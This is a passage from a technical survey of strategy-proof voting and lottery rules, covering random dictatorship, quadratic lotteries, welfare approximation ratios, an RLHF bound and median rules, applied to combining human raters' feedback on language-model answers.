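Gibbard's result for lotteries covers only ranked ballots, but Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that using scores to set the probabilities does not help if the rule must be strategy-proof and unanimous. Suppose there are finitely many options, at least three, and every participant has a single favourite and may hold any utilities between 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. A rule is then strategy-proof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship. A random dictatorship ignores intensities and the order of everything below each participant's favourite, so it could not give the compromise in the last example a larger chance even if both raters could report the 0.7.

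The theorem is harder to prove for scores than for rankings because changing one score could in principle affect every probability, while a swap on a ranked ballot can affect only two under a truthful rule. Dutta and colleagues found a simpler proof than Hylland's. The 2007 journal version of their paper, whose proof relies on the minimum utility differences described below, has a published erratum. Hylland and Nandeibam each have their own proof, so the theorem does not depend on that paper alone.

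The 2005 proof works with participants who are almost indifferent between two options. Suppose Ann likes A best and Ben likes B best.

1. Let Ben value A at almost 1 and everything else, apart from B, much lower. He could get A for certain by putting it first, because the rule is unanimous. His honest report must therefore give him a lottery worth almost 1, so nearly all the probability is on A and B.
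2. Ann's scores for the other options cannot change A's share of that probability. If they did, she would copy whichever scores gave A the larger share. Dutta and colleagues then show that this share is the same for every pair of favourites. Call it λ, which leaves 1 − λ for Ben's favourite.
3. No third option can have a chance of winning. Raising an option's score never lowers its probability under a truthful rule, so if C had a chance in any situation, it would also have one when both raters value it at almost 1. Suppose λ is ½, and in that situation A and B get 45% each and C gets 10%.

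Now suppose Ann likes C best, A almost as much, and B not at all, while Ben still likes B best and C almost as much. If Ann is honest, C and B each get a probability of 50%, so her expected utility is 0.5. If she pretends to like A best and C almost as much, she gets A or C with a probability of 55%, which raises her expected utility to just under 0.55. If the 10% for C came entirely from A's share, Ben would gain from the corresponding lie instead. At least one of them can gain by lying unless C's probability is zero.

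For larger groups, Dutta and colleagues first consider the case where two participants report the same utilities, and treat them as one. The theorem for the smaller group then implies that this pair has a fixed total weight. The rest of the proof shows that the other participants cannot change how this weight is split between the two.

### A smallest difference in utility

The proof relies on options whose values to a participant differ only slightly. Dutta and colleagues therefore consider the case where people cannot discern tiny differences, so any two options a participant values differently are at least η apart on the scale from 0 to 1. In that case, random dictatorship is no longer the only truthful and unanimous rule.

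The counterexample is a rule for two participants and three options. It tosses a fair coin between the participants' favourites, with one exception. If their rankings are opposite and both value the middle option at 0.5 or more, the middle option gets a probability of 2d and each favourite's probability falls by d. This helps both participants if they value the middle option above 0.5.

The limit on d comes from a participant who likes C best, A just η less, and B not at all, when the other ranks them B, C, A. If she is honest, she expects ½ from a toss between C and B. If she pretends to rank them A, C, B, then C becomes the compromise and she expects

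(½ − d)(1 − η) + 2d = ½ − η/2 + d(1 + η)

She gains nothing as long as d is at most η/(2(1 + η)), so the compromise can have a probability of at most η/(1 + η). This limit is about 9% when η is 0.1 and about 1% when η is 0.01.

This exception depends on η, the smallest difference between people's true utilities, so a form with scores from 0 to 10 does not create it. If the participant values A at 0.97 instead of 0.9, then under the rule with the largest d that is safe for η = 0.1, lying raises her expected utility from 0.5 to about 0.53, no matter how coarse the form is.

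Dutta and colleagues also prove that the exceptions vanish as η shrinks. In any sequence of truthful, unanimous rules with ever smaller η, wherever the resulting lotteries converge, they converge to those of a single random dictatorship. Dutta and colleagues could not determine how much probability such a rule can give to options that are nobody's favourite at a given η, and they suspect that very few such rules exist with four or more options.

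### A lottery that rewards exact scores

A rule that isn't unanimous can make good use of intensities. Feige and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Responsive Lotteries*, design lotteries in which a participant's only best report is their exact utilities, up to a change of zero and unit. Their quadratic lottery for three options asks for the value of the middle option when the top one is worth 1 and the bottom one 0. If the participant reports x, the probabilities are

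- top option: (4 − x²)/6
- middle option: (1 + 2x)/6
- bottom option: (1 − x)²/6

They add up to 1. If the middle option's true value is a, a report of x gives an expected utility of

V(x) = (4 − x²)/6 + a(1 + 2x)/6

The derivative is (a − x)/3, which is positive when x < a and negative when x > a, so reporting a is optimal. Misreporting the order of the options cannot help, because the lottery never gives an option less probability than one the participant ranks lower.

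Under the lottery, raising the reported middle value slightly above x gives the middle option more probability. Each extra point takes x points from the top option and 1 − x points from the bottom option, which benefits the participant as long as x is below the true value a. Under a rule that always selects the reported favourite, the reported middle value doesn't affect the outcome, so the participant has no reason to report it accurately.

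| Value of the middle option | Top | Middle | Bottom | Expected utility if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 33.3% | 4.2% | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 58.5% | 40.0% | 1.5% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 1.00 |

With several raters, a developer can draw one at random and apply the lottery to that rater's scores. Honesty stays optimal because only the drawn rater's scores affect the result. But even if all the raters put the same answer first, another answer wins at least a third of the time. The worst answer can also win unless the drawn rater scores the middle answer as highly as the top one. Feige and Tennenholtz note that a participant who ends up with their worst option may regret not having reported the middle one as equal to the best, which would have ruled out that result.

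The reward for accuracy is also small. A rater who values the middle answer at a but reports x loses V(a) − V(x) = (a − x)²/6, which is less than 0.007 when a is 0.7 and x is 0.5. Mixing the lottery with a rule that selects the drawn rater's favourite reduces the waste and keeps exact reports optimal, but weakens this incentive further. If the developer uses the quadratic lottery only one time in ten, the loss from the same error is less than 0.0007. Raters who find it tiring to think about the exact score may not bother to do so.

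Feige and Tennenholtz suggest using such lotteries on a small sample. A company that wants to give all its employees a gift certificate from one of two store chains could offer a few of them a lottery over the two certificates and two sums of cash. The sampled employees get whatever the lottery selects, and the company uses their reports to choose a certificate for everyone else. The sampled employees have no reason to lie if they don't care what their colleagues get. Raters who will use the model they help train don't fit this assumption, since the developer's choice affects them too.

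When Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen wrote, nobody had completely described the strategy-proof rules that use both scores and chance but need not be unanimous. Another theorem that Gibbard published in 1978 goes beyond rankings and again leaves only mixtures of unilateral and duple rules, but it requires each participant to have finitely many possible ballots. A form with eleven possible scores per answer meets this requirement, but a rule that takes exact utilities does not. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also point to known counterexamples to the obvious extensions of Gibbard's result for rankings.

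### Honesty given beliefs about the others

Strategy-proofness requires honesty to be optimal whatever the others report. A rater who doesn't know the other reports might be honest under a weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility. It requires honesty to maximize the rater's expected utility, given the rater's beliefs about the others and assuming they are honest too. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) shows that even under this weaker condition, any ex ante efficient rule must be dictatorial. A rule is ex ante efficient if, before people learn their own preferences, no other rule would raise someone's expected utility without lowering anyone else's.

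They first prove that the efficient rules are those that maximise a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's formula. Unless one participant has all the weight, somebody has a positive weight of at most one half. This person never loses by reporting 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst, and gains on average. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weight, and Ann values answer A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. If both report honestly, A wins only when Ben prefers B by less than 0.2. If Ann instead reports 1 and 0 while Ben stays honest, A wins whenever he prefers B by less than 1.

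The theorem allows people's preferences to be correlated in almost any way, provided that every combination of utilities between 0 and 1 is possible. It applies even when there are only two options. Majority voting is then truthful, but it isn't efficient in this sense, because two people who slightly prefer A outvote one who strongly prefers B.

This proof doesn't apply to a form that fixes each rater's best score at 10 and worst at 0, since nobody can stretch those scores further. But Kikuchi and Koriyama cite an earlier result by Börgers and Postl for two people who rank three options in opposite orders and otherwise differ only in how much they value the middle one. If those values are independent draws from the same distribution, maximising a weighted sum again gives someone a reason to lie, unless one person has all the weight.

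Ehlers, Majumdar, Mishra and Sen (2020) studied rules that satisfy a continuity condition, which excludes certain sudden jumps in the result. According to Kikuchi and Koriyama, they found that if such a rule makes honesty optimal given participants' beliefs, then its result, averaged over the other participants' reports, responds to a change in one participant's utilities only if the change affects how that participant ranks gambles by expected utility. Doubling all of a rater's utilities leaves that ranking unchanged, so the rule cannot give more influence, on average, to raters who care more about the whole decision. It can still respond to where a rater places a middle option between the best and the worst, as the quadratic lottery does.

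### Excluding some preferences

Hylland's proof and the counterexample with a smallest utility difference both depend on people who find two options almost equally good. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, asks what becomes possible if honesty has to be optimal only for people with certain utilities. His rules use ranked ballots, so intensities affect who has a reason to lie but are not used to calculate the outcome.

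One of his rules selects any option that a majority ranks first. If no option has a majority, it draws with equal probability from the options that somebody ranks first. Suppose three raters have different favourites among three answers, and one of them values the answers at 1, a and 0. If she is honest, each answer has a one-third chance and her expected value is (1 + a)/3. If she ranks her second choice first, that answer has a majority and she gets a. She gains from this only if a is more than ½.

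With m options, this rule is truthful for anyone who values their second choice at no more than 1/(m − 1), on a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. The limit falls as options are added, to one ninth with ten answers. A more cautious rule in the same paper selects an option for certain if all but k participants rank it first, and otherwise draws a participant at random. It is truthful for anyone who values their second choice at no more than 1/(k + 1), however many options there are. A developer who only wants to overrule a single dissenter can set k = 1, which makes the limit ½.

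A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other one in a pairwise majority vote. Lederer also shows that with four or more options, no rule can both select the Condorcet winner when one exists and give voters no reason to misreport, even if only one utility function is allowed for each ranking. With three options, a rule can do both if everyone values their middle option at exactly ½.

When people are nearly indifferent between their top two options, a strategy-proof rule can again be only slightly more decisive than random dictatorship. Suppose a rule must give no incentive to misreport to raters who value their second of three answers at 0.98, and must never select an answer if everyone prefers another. By Lederer's bound, it then cannot guarantee more than a 95% chance to an answer that nine of ten raters rank first. Random dictatorship with equal probabilities already gives that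 answer 90%. Raters who compare several samples from the same language model may often be this close to indifference, which would make Lederer's more decisive rules hard to justify for such comparisons.

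## How much welfare a truthful rule gives up without payments

Suppose ten raters each value a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at 0.9, and everything else at 0. Selecting the shared second choice gives an average welfare of 0.9. Random dictatorship always selects somebody's favourite, which is worth 1 to one rater and 0 to the other nine, so its average welfare is 0.1.

Some truthful rules do better in this case but worse in others. The table gives the average welfare of four of them when there are eleven options. In the last column, all ten raters have the same favourite and value nothing else.

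| Truthful rule | Different favourites, shared second choice | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Any option, with equal chances | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Majority vote between two random options | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| One of a random rater's top two, by coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best option | 0.90 | 1.00 |

To rank such rules, we need a single measure. The approximation ratio of a rule is the lowest value, over all possible preferences, of

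expected welfare under the rule / welfare of the best option

A rule with a ratio of 0.5 always achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen took this measure from computer science because they knew of none in voting theory that could identify the best of the many truthful rules that use chance. They assume that each rater's utilities run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, with no ties. With only two options, every rater gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so a majority vote always selects the option with the highest welfare and has a ratio of 1. With three or more options, no truthful rule has a ratio of 1.

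### Many options

Picking one of m options uniformly at random has a ratio of about 1/m. Random dictatorship is not much better, as adding more raters with their own favourites to the first example shows. A majority vote between two random options is far worse. Suppose three equally large groups each have their own favourite, rank the other two groups' favourites last, and value everything else at almost nothing. Two thirds of the raters then prefer any option that is nobody's favourite to a given favourite, so a favourite can win only if both drawn options are favourites. With 100 options, the chance of that is 0.06%.

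Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a rule with a better guarantee, which uses only rankings:

- with probability 3/4, select any option with equal chances;
- with probability 1/4, draw a rater and select one of that rater's top √m options with equal chances.

They prove that its ratio is at least 0.37m^(-3/4). The worst case for a rule like this has all utilities close to 0 or 1, because we can move a utility in between up or down without changing the ranking, and one of the two directions lowers the ratio or leaves it unchanged.

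With 100 options, the rule looks at the drawn rater's top ten. Let A be the best option. There are three cases:

1. *A's average utility is at most 0.63.* Every rater values some option at 1, so an equal-chance pick averages at least 0.01. The rule makes this pick three quarters of the time, which gives at least 0.0075/0.63, or about 1.2%, of the best welfare.
2. *Each rater's utilities for all 100 options add up to at least 1.58 on average.* The equal-chance pick then averages at least 0.0158. Three quarters of that is again about 1.2% of A's welfare, which can't exceed 1.
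3. *Neither is true.* More than 63% of raters then value A at almost 1. A rater who does so without having A in their top ten must value at least eleven options at almost 1. Fewer than 15% can do this without pushing the average sum above 1.58. At least 48% therefore have A in their top ten, and the rule selects A with a probability of at least 1/4 × 0.48 × 1/10, or 1.2%.

The guarantee of about 1.2% is barely better than the 1% from picking one of the 100 options uniformly at random. The formula exceeds the random pick's 1/m only when there are at least 54 options, and with 10,000 options it gives 0.037% instead of 0.01%. Even if all raters put the same one of 100 options first, the rule picks that option only 3.25% of the time.

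No truthful rule based on rankings can do much better when there are many options. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that for 20 or more options, there are preferences for which every such rule achieves at most 5m^(-2/3) of the best welfare. Their construction is easy to follow with 1,001 options, one of which we call Z:

- 1,000 raters each have a different favourite among the other options, value everything else at almost nothing, and rank Z last.
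- 100 raters value Z at almost 1 but rank ten other options slightly above it. No two of these raters share any of the ten.

Z has a total of almost 100, and every other option has about 2. We can assume that the rule treats all options alike, because shuffling their names at random does not lower its ratio. If the rule draws one rater, it cannot give Z a higher chance than an option that this rater ranks above Z, because the rater would then gain by swapping the two. Z's chance is therefore at most 1/11 when the rule draws one of the 100, which happens only one time in eleven, so Z wins less than 1% of the time overall. Majority votes between two random options include Z even less often. Any other winner yields about 2% of the best welfare, so the rule achieves less than 3%.

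*Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) closed the gap between m^(-3/4) and m^(-2/3) up to a constant factor. Lee's rule chooses, with equal probability, either the drawn rater's favourite or a random pick from that rater's top m^(1/3) options. With eleven options it uses the top two, and it would score 0.30 and 0.75 in the opening table.

Lee also claims to have settled the question for rules that use scores, arguing that every truthful rule is ordinal. Feige and Tennenholtz's quadratic lottery is a counterexample because it is truthful yet responds to the value of the middle option. The m^(-2/3) ceiling still covers rules that use one randomly drawn rater's scores. What a truthful rule could achieve by combining several raters' scores was still open when Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen wrote.

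The ceiling they prove for all truthful rules is much higher, at 0.94. It follows from an example with three raters.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

To achieve 94% of 2.3, a rule must select A with a probability of at least 54%. Rater 1 then expects at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1, or 0.838. If she reports that A is worth almost nothing to her, the reported totals become 1.6, 2 and 1. The rule must now achieve 94% of 2, so the probabilities a, b and c of the three options must satisfy

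1.6a + 2b + c ≥ 1.88

Since a + b + c = 1, this means 0.6a + b is at least 0.88. Her true expected utility, 0.7a + b, is at least as large. She gains by lying, so no truthful rule can guarantee 94%.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that if raters may value options exactly equally, the ceiling drops much further, towards zero as the number of options m grows, though only as fast as log log m / log m. The proof requires vastly more options than raters. With nine raters, for example, it requires at least 59,049 options. A language model can produce that many different answers to a prompt, but the proof does not cover a project that compares only a handful of samples.

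The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) describes results that help separate the loss due to truthfulness from the loss due to ignoring intensities, though under a different utility scale. On that scale, the best truthful rules that use chance are essentially ordinal, and they come within logarithmic factors of the best ordinal rules that need not be truthful. Most of the loss there comes from using rankings alone, and requiring truthfulness too adds little.

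### Three options

With three options the guarantees are less bleak, and intensities demonstrably help. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give these limits for large numbers of raters:

| Truthful rules considered | Best possible ratio |
|---|---|
| Use one random rater's ranking | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Use any number of rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Use one random rater's scores | above 0.660, at most 0.75 |
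| All truthful rules | above 0.660, below 0.94 |

The two ceilings for rankings come from treating the problem as a game in which a designer picks a rule and an opponent picks the preferences. Five sets of preferences for 23,000 raters were enough to show that no ranking rule can guarantee more than 0.641.

The rule that exceeds 0.660 uses random dictatorship 29% of the time and the quadratic lottery 71% of the time. The lottery's ratio on its own is only about 0.618. The mixture beats every ranking rule because it gives a good compromise more probability than a worthless one. The drawn rater's second choice gets a probability of 12% if it is worth nothing and 35.5% if it is worth almost as much as the favourite.

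For comparison, a ranking rule that achieves 0.610 selects the drawn rater's favourite 49% of the time and otherwise picks one of that rater's top two with equal probability. It therefore selects the second choice about 26% of the time, however much the rater values it. The table shows the share of the best possible welfare that each of the two rules achieves when everyone has the same second choice.

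| Preferences | Ranking rule | Score rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raters split evenly between two favourites, second choice worth almost 1 | 63% | 68% |
| Raters split 60 to 40, second choice worth almost 0 | 65% | 76% |

With three raters, the best ratio for ranking rules is exactly 2/3, and a majority vote between two random options achieves it. No ranking rule can do better when the raters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A rule that treats all raters alike and all options alike must give each option a one-third chance here. If the third rater values A at almost 1 and the other two raters value their second choices at almost 0, A's total is about 2 and the other options' totals are about 1 each. The rule's expected total is then about 4/3, or 2/3 of the maximum.

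Truthful rules can give up much less welfare in ordinary disagreements than in these worst cases. With Ann, Ben and Cara's honest scores for the three draft answers, the balanced answer has the highest total, 21. The expected total is 16.7 under random dictatorship, or 79% of the highest, and 17.8 under the score rule, or 85%.

### The assumed utility scale

All these ratios depend on putting every rater's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1. Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015), in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, allow any non-negative utilities and prove that, with enough raters, no truthful rule can guarantee more than 1/m of the best welfare, even if it uses randomness and raters' scores. Picking one of the m options uniformly at random already guarantees that much.

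Suppose ten raters each value a different one of ten options at 1 and everything else at 0. At least one option has a 10% chance or less of being chosen. Now suppose the rater who wants that option values it at 1,000 instead. A truthful rule can't raise the option's chance in response, because a rater who valued it at only 1 would then report 1,000. The expected total value is therefore at most 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9, while the best option is worth 1,000. As we replace 1,000 with larger numbers, this limit falls toward 10% of the best option's value.

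The loss in this example disappears when each rater's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rater's 1,000 becomes a 1, and each of the ten options has a total of 1, so every choice is optimal. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure welfare after this rescaling, so a rule loses nothing by ignoring the difference between 1 and 1,000. With two options, a majority vote has a ratio of 1 on their scale, while no truthful rule can guarantee more than 1/2 if utilities have no common scale.

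The ratios improve only if every rater's best option counts as exactly 1 and their worst as 0. Capping the scores at 1 is not enough. Dividing every utility in the example by 1,000 puts them all between 0 and 1, but the share is still about 10%. Lee makes the same point about raters who need not use the full range.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen concede that this choice of scale is arguably ad hoc, but defend it on the grounds that range voting is meant to maximise welfare measured this way. The scale suits a developer who wants every rater to count equally, but a good ratio on it is weak evidence of how well a rule serves the raters who care most.

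### A bound for RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same kind of analysis to RLHF with k raters. Under any strategy-proof method, the worst-case loss of average welfare is at least (k − 1)/k, however many labels each rater supplies (Theorem 3.5), and the approximation ratio is at most 1/k (Corollary 3.6). With ten raters, these bounds are 0.9 and 10%.

The proof turns an RLHF method into a voting rule. There is a single prompt, and each possible answer has a feature of its own, so a rater's reward for one answer implies nothing about the others. Each voter's ranking becomes a reward function that gives 1 to the top answer, almost 1 to the second, and almost 0 to the rest, in the right order. The voting rule selects whatever answer the RLHF method would select for raters with these rewards. If the method is strategy-proof and doesn't use chance, so is the voting rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite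 theorem leaves two possibilities:

- *One rater is a dictator.* Let the dictator like A best and B almost as much, while the other nine raters like B best and A least. The method selects A, with an average reward of 0.1, although B's average is almost 1.
- *Only two answers can ever win.* If all raters agree that two other answers are the best, the method selects something worth almost nothing.

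The argument requires at least four answers and raters who may rank them in any order. It does not apply if shared features rule out some rankings, and the bound does not hold for some problems with more structure. The bound also does not describe a typical loss, since the dictator in the example disagrees completely with everyone else about A.

The proof for policies that use chance extends the example that opened this section. Each of the k raters has a different favourite, but all share a second choice worth almost 1. This second choice can be any of K further answers, where K is large. Kleine Buening and colleagues read Gibbard's theorem as allowing only mixtures of dictatorships and duple rules. Dictatorships never select the shared second choice. A duple rule can select only two answers, so at least one of the K candidates has a chance of at most 2/K. With ten raters and 1,000 candidates,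 the average welfare is then at most about 0.102.

But this step has a gap, because Gibbard's theorem allows all unilateral rules, not just dictatorships. A coin toss between a random rater's top two answers is truthful and selects the shared second choice half the time. With ten raters, its average welfare in these examples is about 0.55, far above the claimed limit. Gibbard's theorem also requires honesty to be optimal for every set of utilities that fits a ranking, but the reduction covers only one set per ranking.

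The argument by Fotakis and colleagues does not rely on Gibbard's theorem, so it closes the gap. Suppose ten raters each want a different one of ten answers, but all value their favourites at almost nothing. At least one answer then has at most a 10% chance of being chosen. If the rater who wants that answer comes to value it at 10, a truthful policy cannot raise its chance. The answer now has an average reward of 1, but the policy gets only about 0.1. This reproduces the loss of 0.9 and the ratio of 10%.

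The repaired argument works only if raters' rewards differ greatly in scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow this, because they cap only the length of each rater's weight vector. If no reward can exceed 1, the same example still gives a ratio of 10%, but the loss is only 0.09, because the best answer averages just 0.1.

If instead every rater's rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit of 1/k does not hold for policies that use chance. With 1,000 raters and three answers, that limit would be 0.1% of the best welfare, but the mixture of random dictatorship and the quadratic lottery guarantees 66%. Even without a common scale, picking one of the three answers with equal chance guarantees a third of the best welfare, as long as no reward is negative. The 1/k limit can therefore apply to a policy that uses chance only if there are at least as many answers as raters, whereas it can apply to a policy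 that always gives a single answer when there are just four answers.

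## Median rules for scores and reward parameters

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out truthful median rules when the options are numbers and each rater wants the result close to their own ideal number.

Suppose a developer wants to set the usual length of an answer, and five raters want 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10 sentences. The mean and median are both 6. The table shows what happens when the rater who wants 10 exaggerates.

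| Last rater's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (true) | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 |
| 30 | 10 | 6 |

With an odd number of raters, nobody can gain by misreporting to the median rule:

- A rater whose ideal is the median already gets it.
- If her ideal is above the median, any other report above the median changes nothing. A report below it either changes nothing or lowers the result, which takes it further from her ideal.
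- If her ideal is below the median, the same argument applies in reverse.

This proof requires single-peaked preferences, meaning each rater has an ideal and likes the result less as it moves away from it in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if the politician liked 70% second best and 40% third best. Preferences needn't be symmetric, because the proof never compares numbers on opposite sides of the ideal.

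A rater who wants either very short or very thorough answers does not have single-peaked preferences, and may gain by lying. Suppose she likes answers of 2 sentences best, 20 second best and 8 least, and the other two raters report 8 and 20. If she honestly reports 2, the median is 8, but if she reports 20, the median is 20, which she prefers.

The median depends on each rater's ideal but not on how much they mind missing it. Ignoring this intensity doesn't increase the total loss if every rater loses one point per sentence of distance, because the median minimises the total distance. In the example, the total loss is 10 points at 6 sentences and 11 at either 5 or 7. But if the last rater loses five points per sentence, the total loss is 26 at 6 sentences and only 20 at 10.

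No truthful rule can respond to this difference if every number is a possible outcome. Elkind and colleagues cite proofs that, when preferences are single-peaked, such a rule can use only the raters' ideal numbers.

### Fixed extra votes

With an even number of raters, using the midpoint of the two middle reports can give raters an incentive to misreport. If one rater wants 4 sentences and the other wants 8, the midpoint is 6, but the first rater can get 4 by reporting 0. Adding a fixed vote, say at 6, removes this incentive.

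Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 how far this idea extends. A rule for single-peaked preferences is strategy-proof, treats all raters alike and never picks a number when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody, if and only if it has the form

median(r₁, …, rₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁)

where r₁ to rₙ are the raters' reported ideals. The numbers α₁ to αₙ₋₁ are extra votes, often called phantom voters, which the developer fixes in advance. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, also give a version with n + 1 fixed votes for rules that may be wasteful. If all n + 1 are at 6, for example, the result is always 6.

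The choice of fixed votes determines how much influence a minority has. Suppose five raters use a scale from 0 to 10, and two report 0 while three report 10.

| Four fixed votes | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | ordinary median | 10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | lowest report | 0 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | evenly spaced votes | 6 |

The evenly spaced votes give 6, which is also the mean, but in general they only approximate the mean of the honest reports. In the earlier example of strategic averaging, eight raters thought an answer deserved 7 and two thought it deserved 2, and their exaggerations pushed the average to 7. If the developer instead adds fixed votes at each whole number from 1 to 9 and takes the median, honest reports also give 7, and no rater has to guess what the others will do.

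### Raters who care about the score and raters who care about the winner

Raters may care directly about the length of an answer. When they score answers, the median is truthful only if they want the resulting scores to be close to their own.

Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) make this assumption about reviewers of scientific papers in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*. Each reviewer scores a paper on criteria such as novelty and technical quality, and also gives an overall recommendation. Noothigattu and colleagues want to learn one formula that turns criteria scores into recommendations the way the whole community would. They fit it by minimising its errors, and ask how to combine the errors. An exponent p sets how the errors on the papers one reviewer scored are combined, and an exponent q sets how the totals of different reviewers are combined.

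The formula must meet three requirements: it must match the reviewers when they all agree, it must not rank a paper below one with clearly worse recommendations, and no reviewer can bring its recommendations closer to their own by lying. Only p = q = 1, which adds up absolute errors, meets all three. If every reviewer reads every paper and they agree on its criteria scores, this choice gives each paper its median recommendation. Squared errors, with p = q = 2, would give the mean. On 9,197 reviews from the 2017 IJCAI conference on AI, the papers selected with p = q = 1 overlapped by 79.2% with those the conference had accepted. The overlap indicates how much the method would change decisions, but not whether reviewers would be more honest.

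This model does not cover a reviewer who mainly wants a rival's paper rejected, or a rater who cares which answer wins when the developer selects the one with the higher median score.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Rater 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Median | 7 | 6 |
| Median if rater 1 scores A 0 | 5 | 6 |

Rater 1 prefers B and can make it win by giving A a 0. This lie moves A's median further from the score she thinks A deserves, but she only wants B to win.

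### Several numbers at once

If raters choose several numbers, such as a length and a degree of warmth, the developer can take the median of each number separately. Raters cannot gain by misreporting under this coordinate-wise median if the developer can implement every combination of numbers and each rater's ideal for one number does not depend on the others. A false report then either leaves a number unchanged or moves it away from the rater's ideal.

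Suppose a rater wants 8 paragraphs and 8 sources, but cares most that the two numbers match. The other two raters report 2 paragraphs with 1 source, and 3 paragraphs with 9 sources. If she reports 8 and 8, the medians are 3 paragraphs and 8 sources. She would rather have 3 of each, and she can get that by reporting 3 sources instead of 8. Her ideal number of sources depends on the number of paragraphs, so the guarantee does not apply.

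The result also depends on which quantities the developer asks about. Suppose three raters want (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3) on two features. The coordinate-wise median is (1, 1). If the developer instead asks for the sum and the difference, the medians are 4 and 0, which corresponds to (2, 2). A developer makes this kind of choice too when choosing the features of a reward model.

A coordinate-wise median can produce an impossible result. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three voters divide a budget among three projects and want (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each project's median share is 0, so no project gets any money. Even if (0, 0, 0) were allowed, the voters could all do better by misreporting together. That result is at distance 1 from each voter's ideal, but if they all report (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), that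 becomes the result, and the distance falls to 0.82. In one dimension, by contrast, Moulin's rules also withstand manipulation by groups.

Laraki and Varloot combine probabilities over ordered grades by taking medians of cumulative probabilities, which ensures that the combined probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three raters are each certain about an answer's grade, but one says poor, one fair and one good. The median probability of each grade is 0, so those medians don't add up to 1. The median probability is 0 for "poor or worse" and 1 for "fair or worse", so the cumulative method gives "fair" a probability of 1. If evenly spaced fixed votes are added before taking the medians, each grade gets a probability of one third. Both versions are strategy-proof if each rater wants the combined probability of "this grade or worse" to be close to their own for every grade.

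El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 1984 theorem by Kim and Roush showing that, in two dimensions, the only strategy-proof, continuous rules that treat all voters alike are coordinate-wise medians, possibly with fixed votes added.

### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. If every rater pulled the result towards their report with equal force, however far away the report was, the result would come to rest at this point. The geometric median doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and in the budget example it gives each project a third. Secure machine learning systems use it because no minority of colluding users can move it wherever they like, but it is not truthful in two or more dimensions.

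Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara choose a length and a degree of warmth. Ann wants (0, 0), Ben wants (0, 10), and Cara wants such long answers that she always pulls straight towards greater length. The result is the point where their three equal pulls balance, which requires the pulls to be 120 degrees apart. If Ben is honest, the result is about (2.9, 5), which is 5.8 from his ideal. If he asks for (0, 15), it is about (4.3, 7.5), which is only 5 from his ideal. Honesty therefore leaves him 1.15 times as far from his ideal as this lie does, and no other lie would bring him closer here.

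El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed factor limits this gain in general. In their construction, the other voters' reports lie almost on a single line. The result moves easily along the line but hardly at all across it, so a voter does best by reporting a point closer to the line than their ideal. The gain is large only if the ideal lies in a very particular place, so the researchers expect strong incentives to lie to be rare in practice. They also warn of a vicious cycle in which each lie brings the reports closer to the line and makes further lies more rewarding. Voters would eventually, in effect, ignore every dimension except the most polarised one.

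They do find a limit when there are many voters whose reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. With high probability, a voter's honest distance is then at most 1 + α times the distance they could get by lying, apart from a margin that vanishes as voters are added. The value of α depends on a matrix H, which describes how strongly the others' pulls resist a small shift of the result in each direction:

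α = max over directions x of ‖x‖‖Hx‖ / (xᵀHx) − 1

If the resistance is the same in all directions, α is 0 and honesty is optimal in the limit. Otherwise, let Λ be the strongest resistance divided by the weakest. Then α lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1. For Λ = 4, the bounds are 0.25 and 3.

A large factor can still mean a small gain. For a given spread of opinions, one voter can move the result less as more voters are added, so the whole distance at stake may be tiny. In a simulation with 500,000 points and 5,000 strategic voters who all wanted the same result, El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that the factor grew as they stretched the distribution in one direction.

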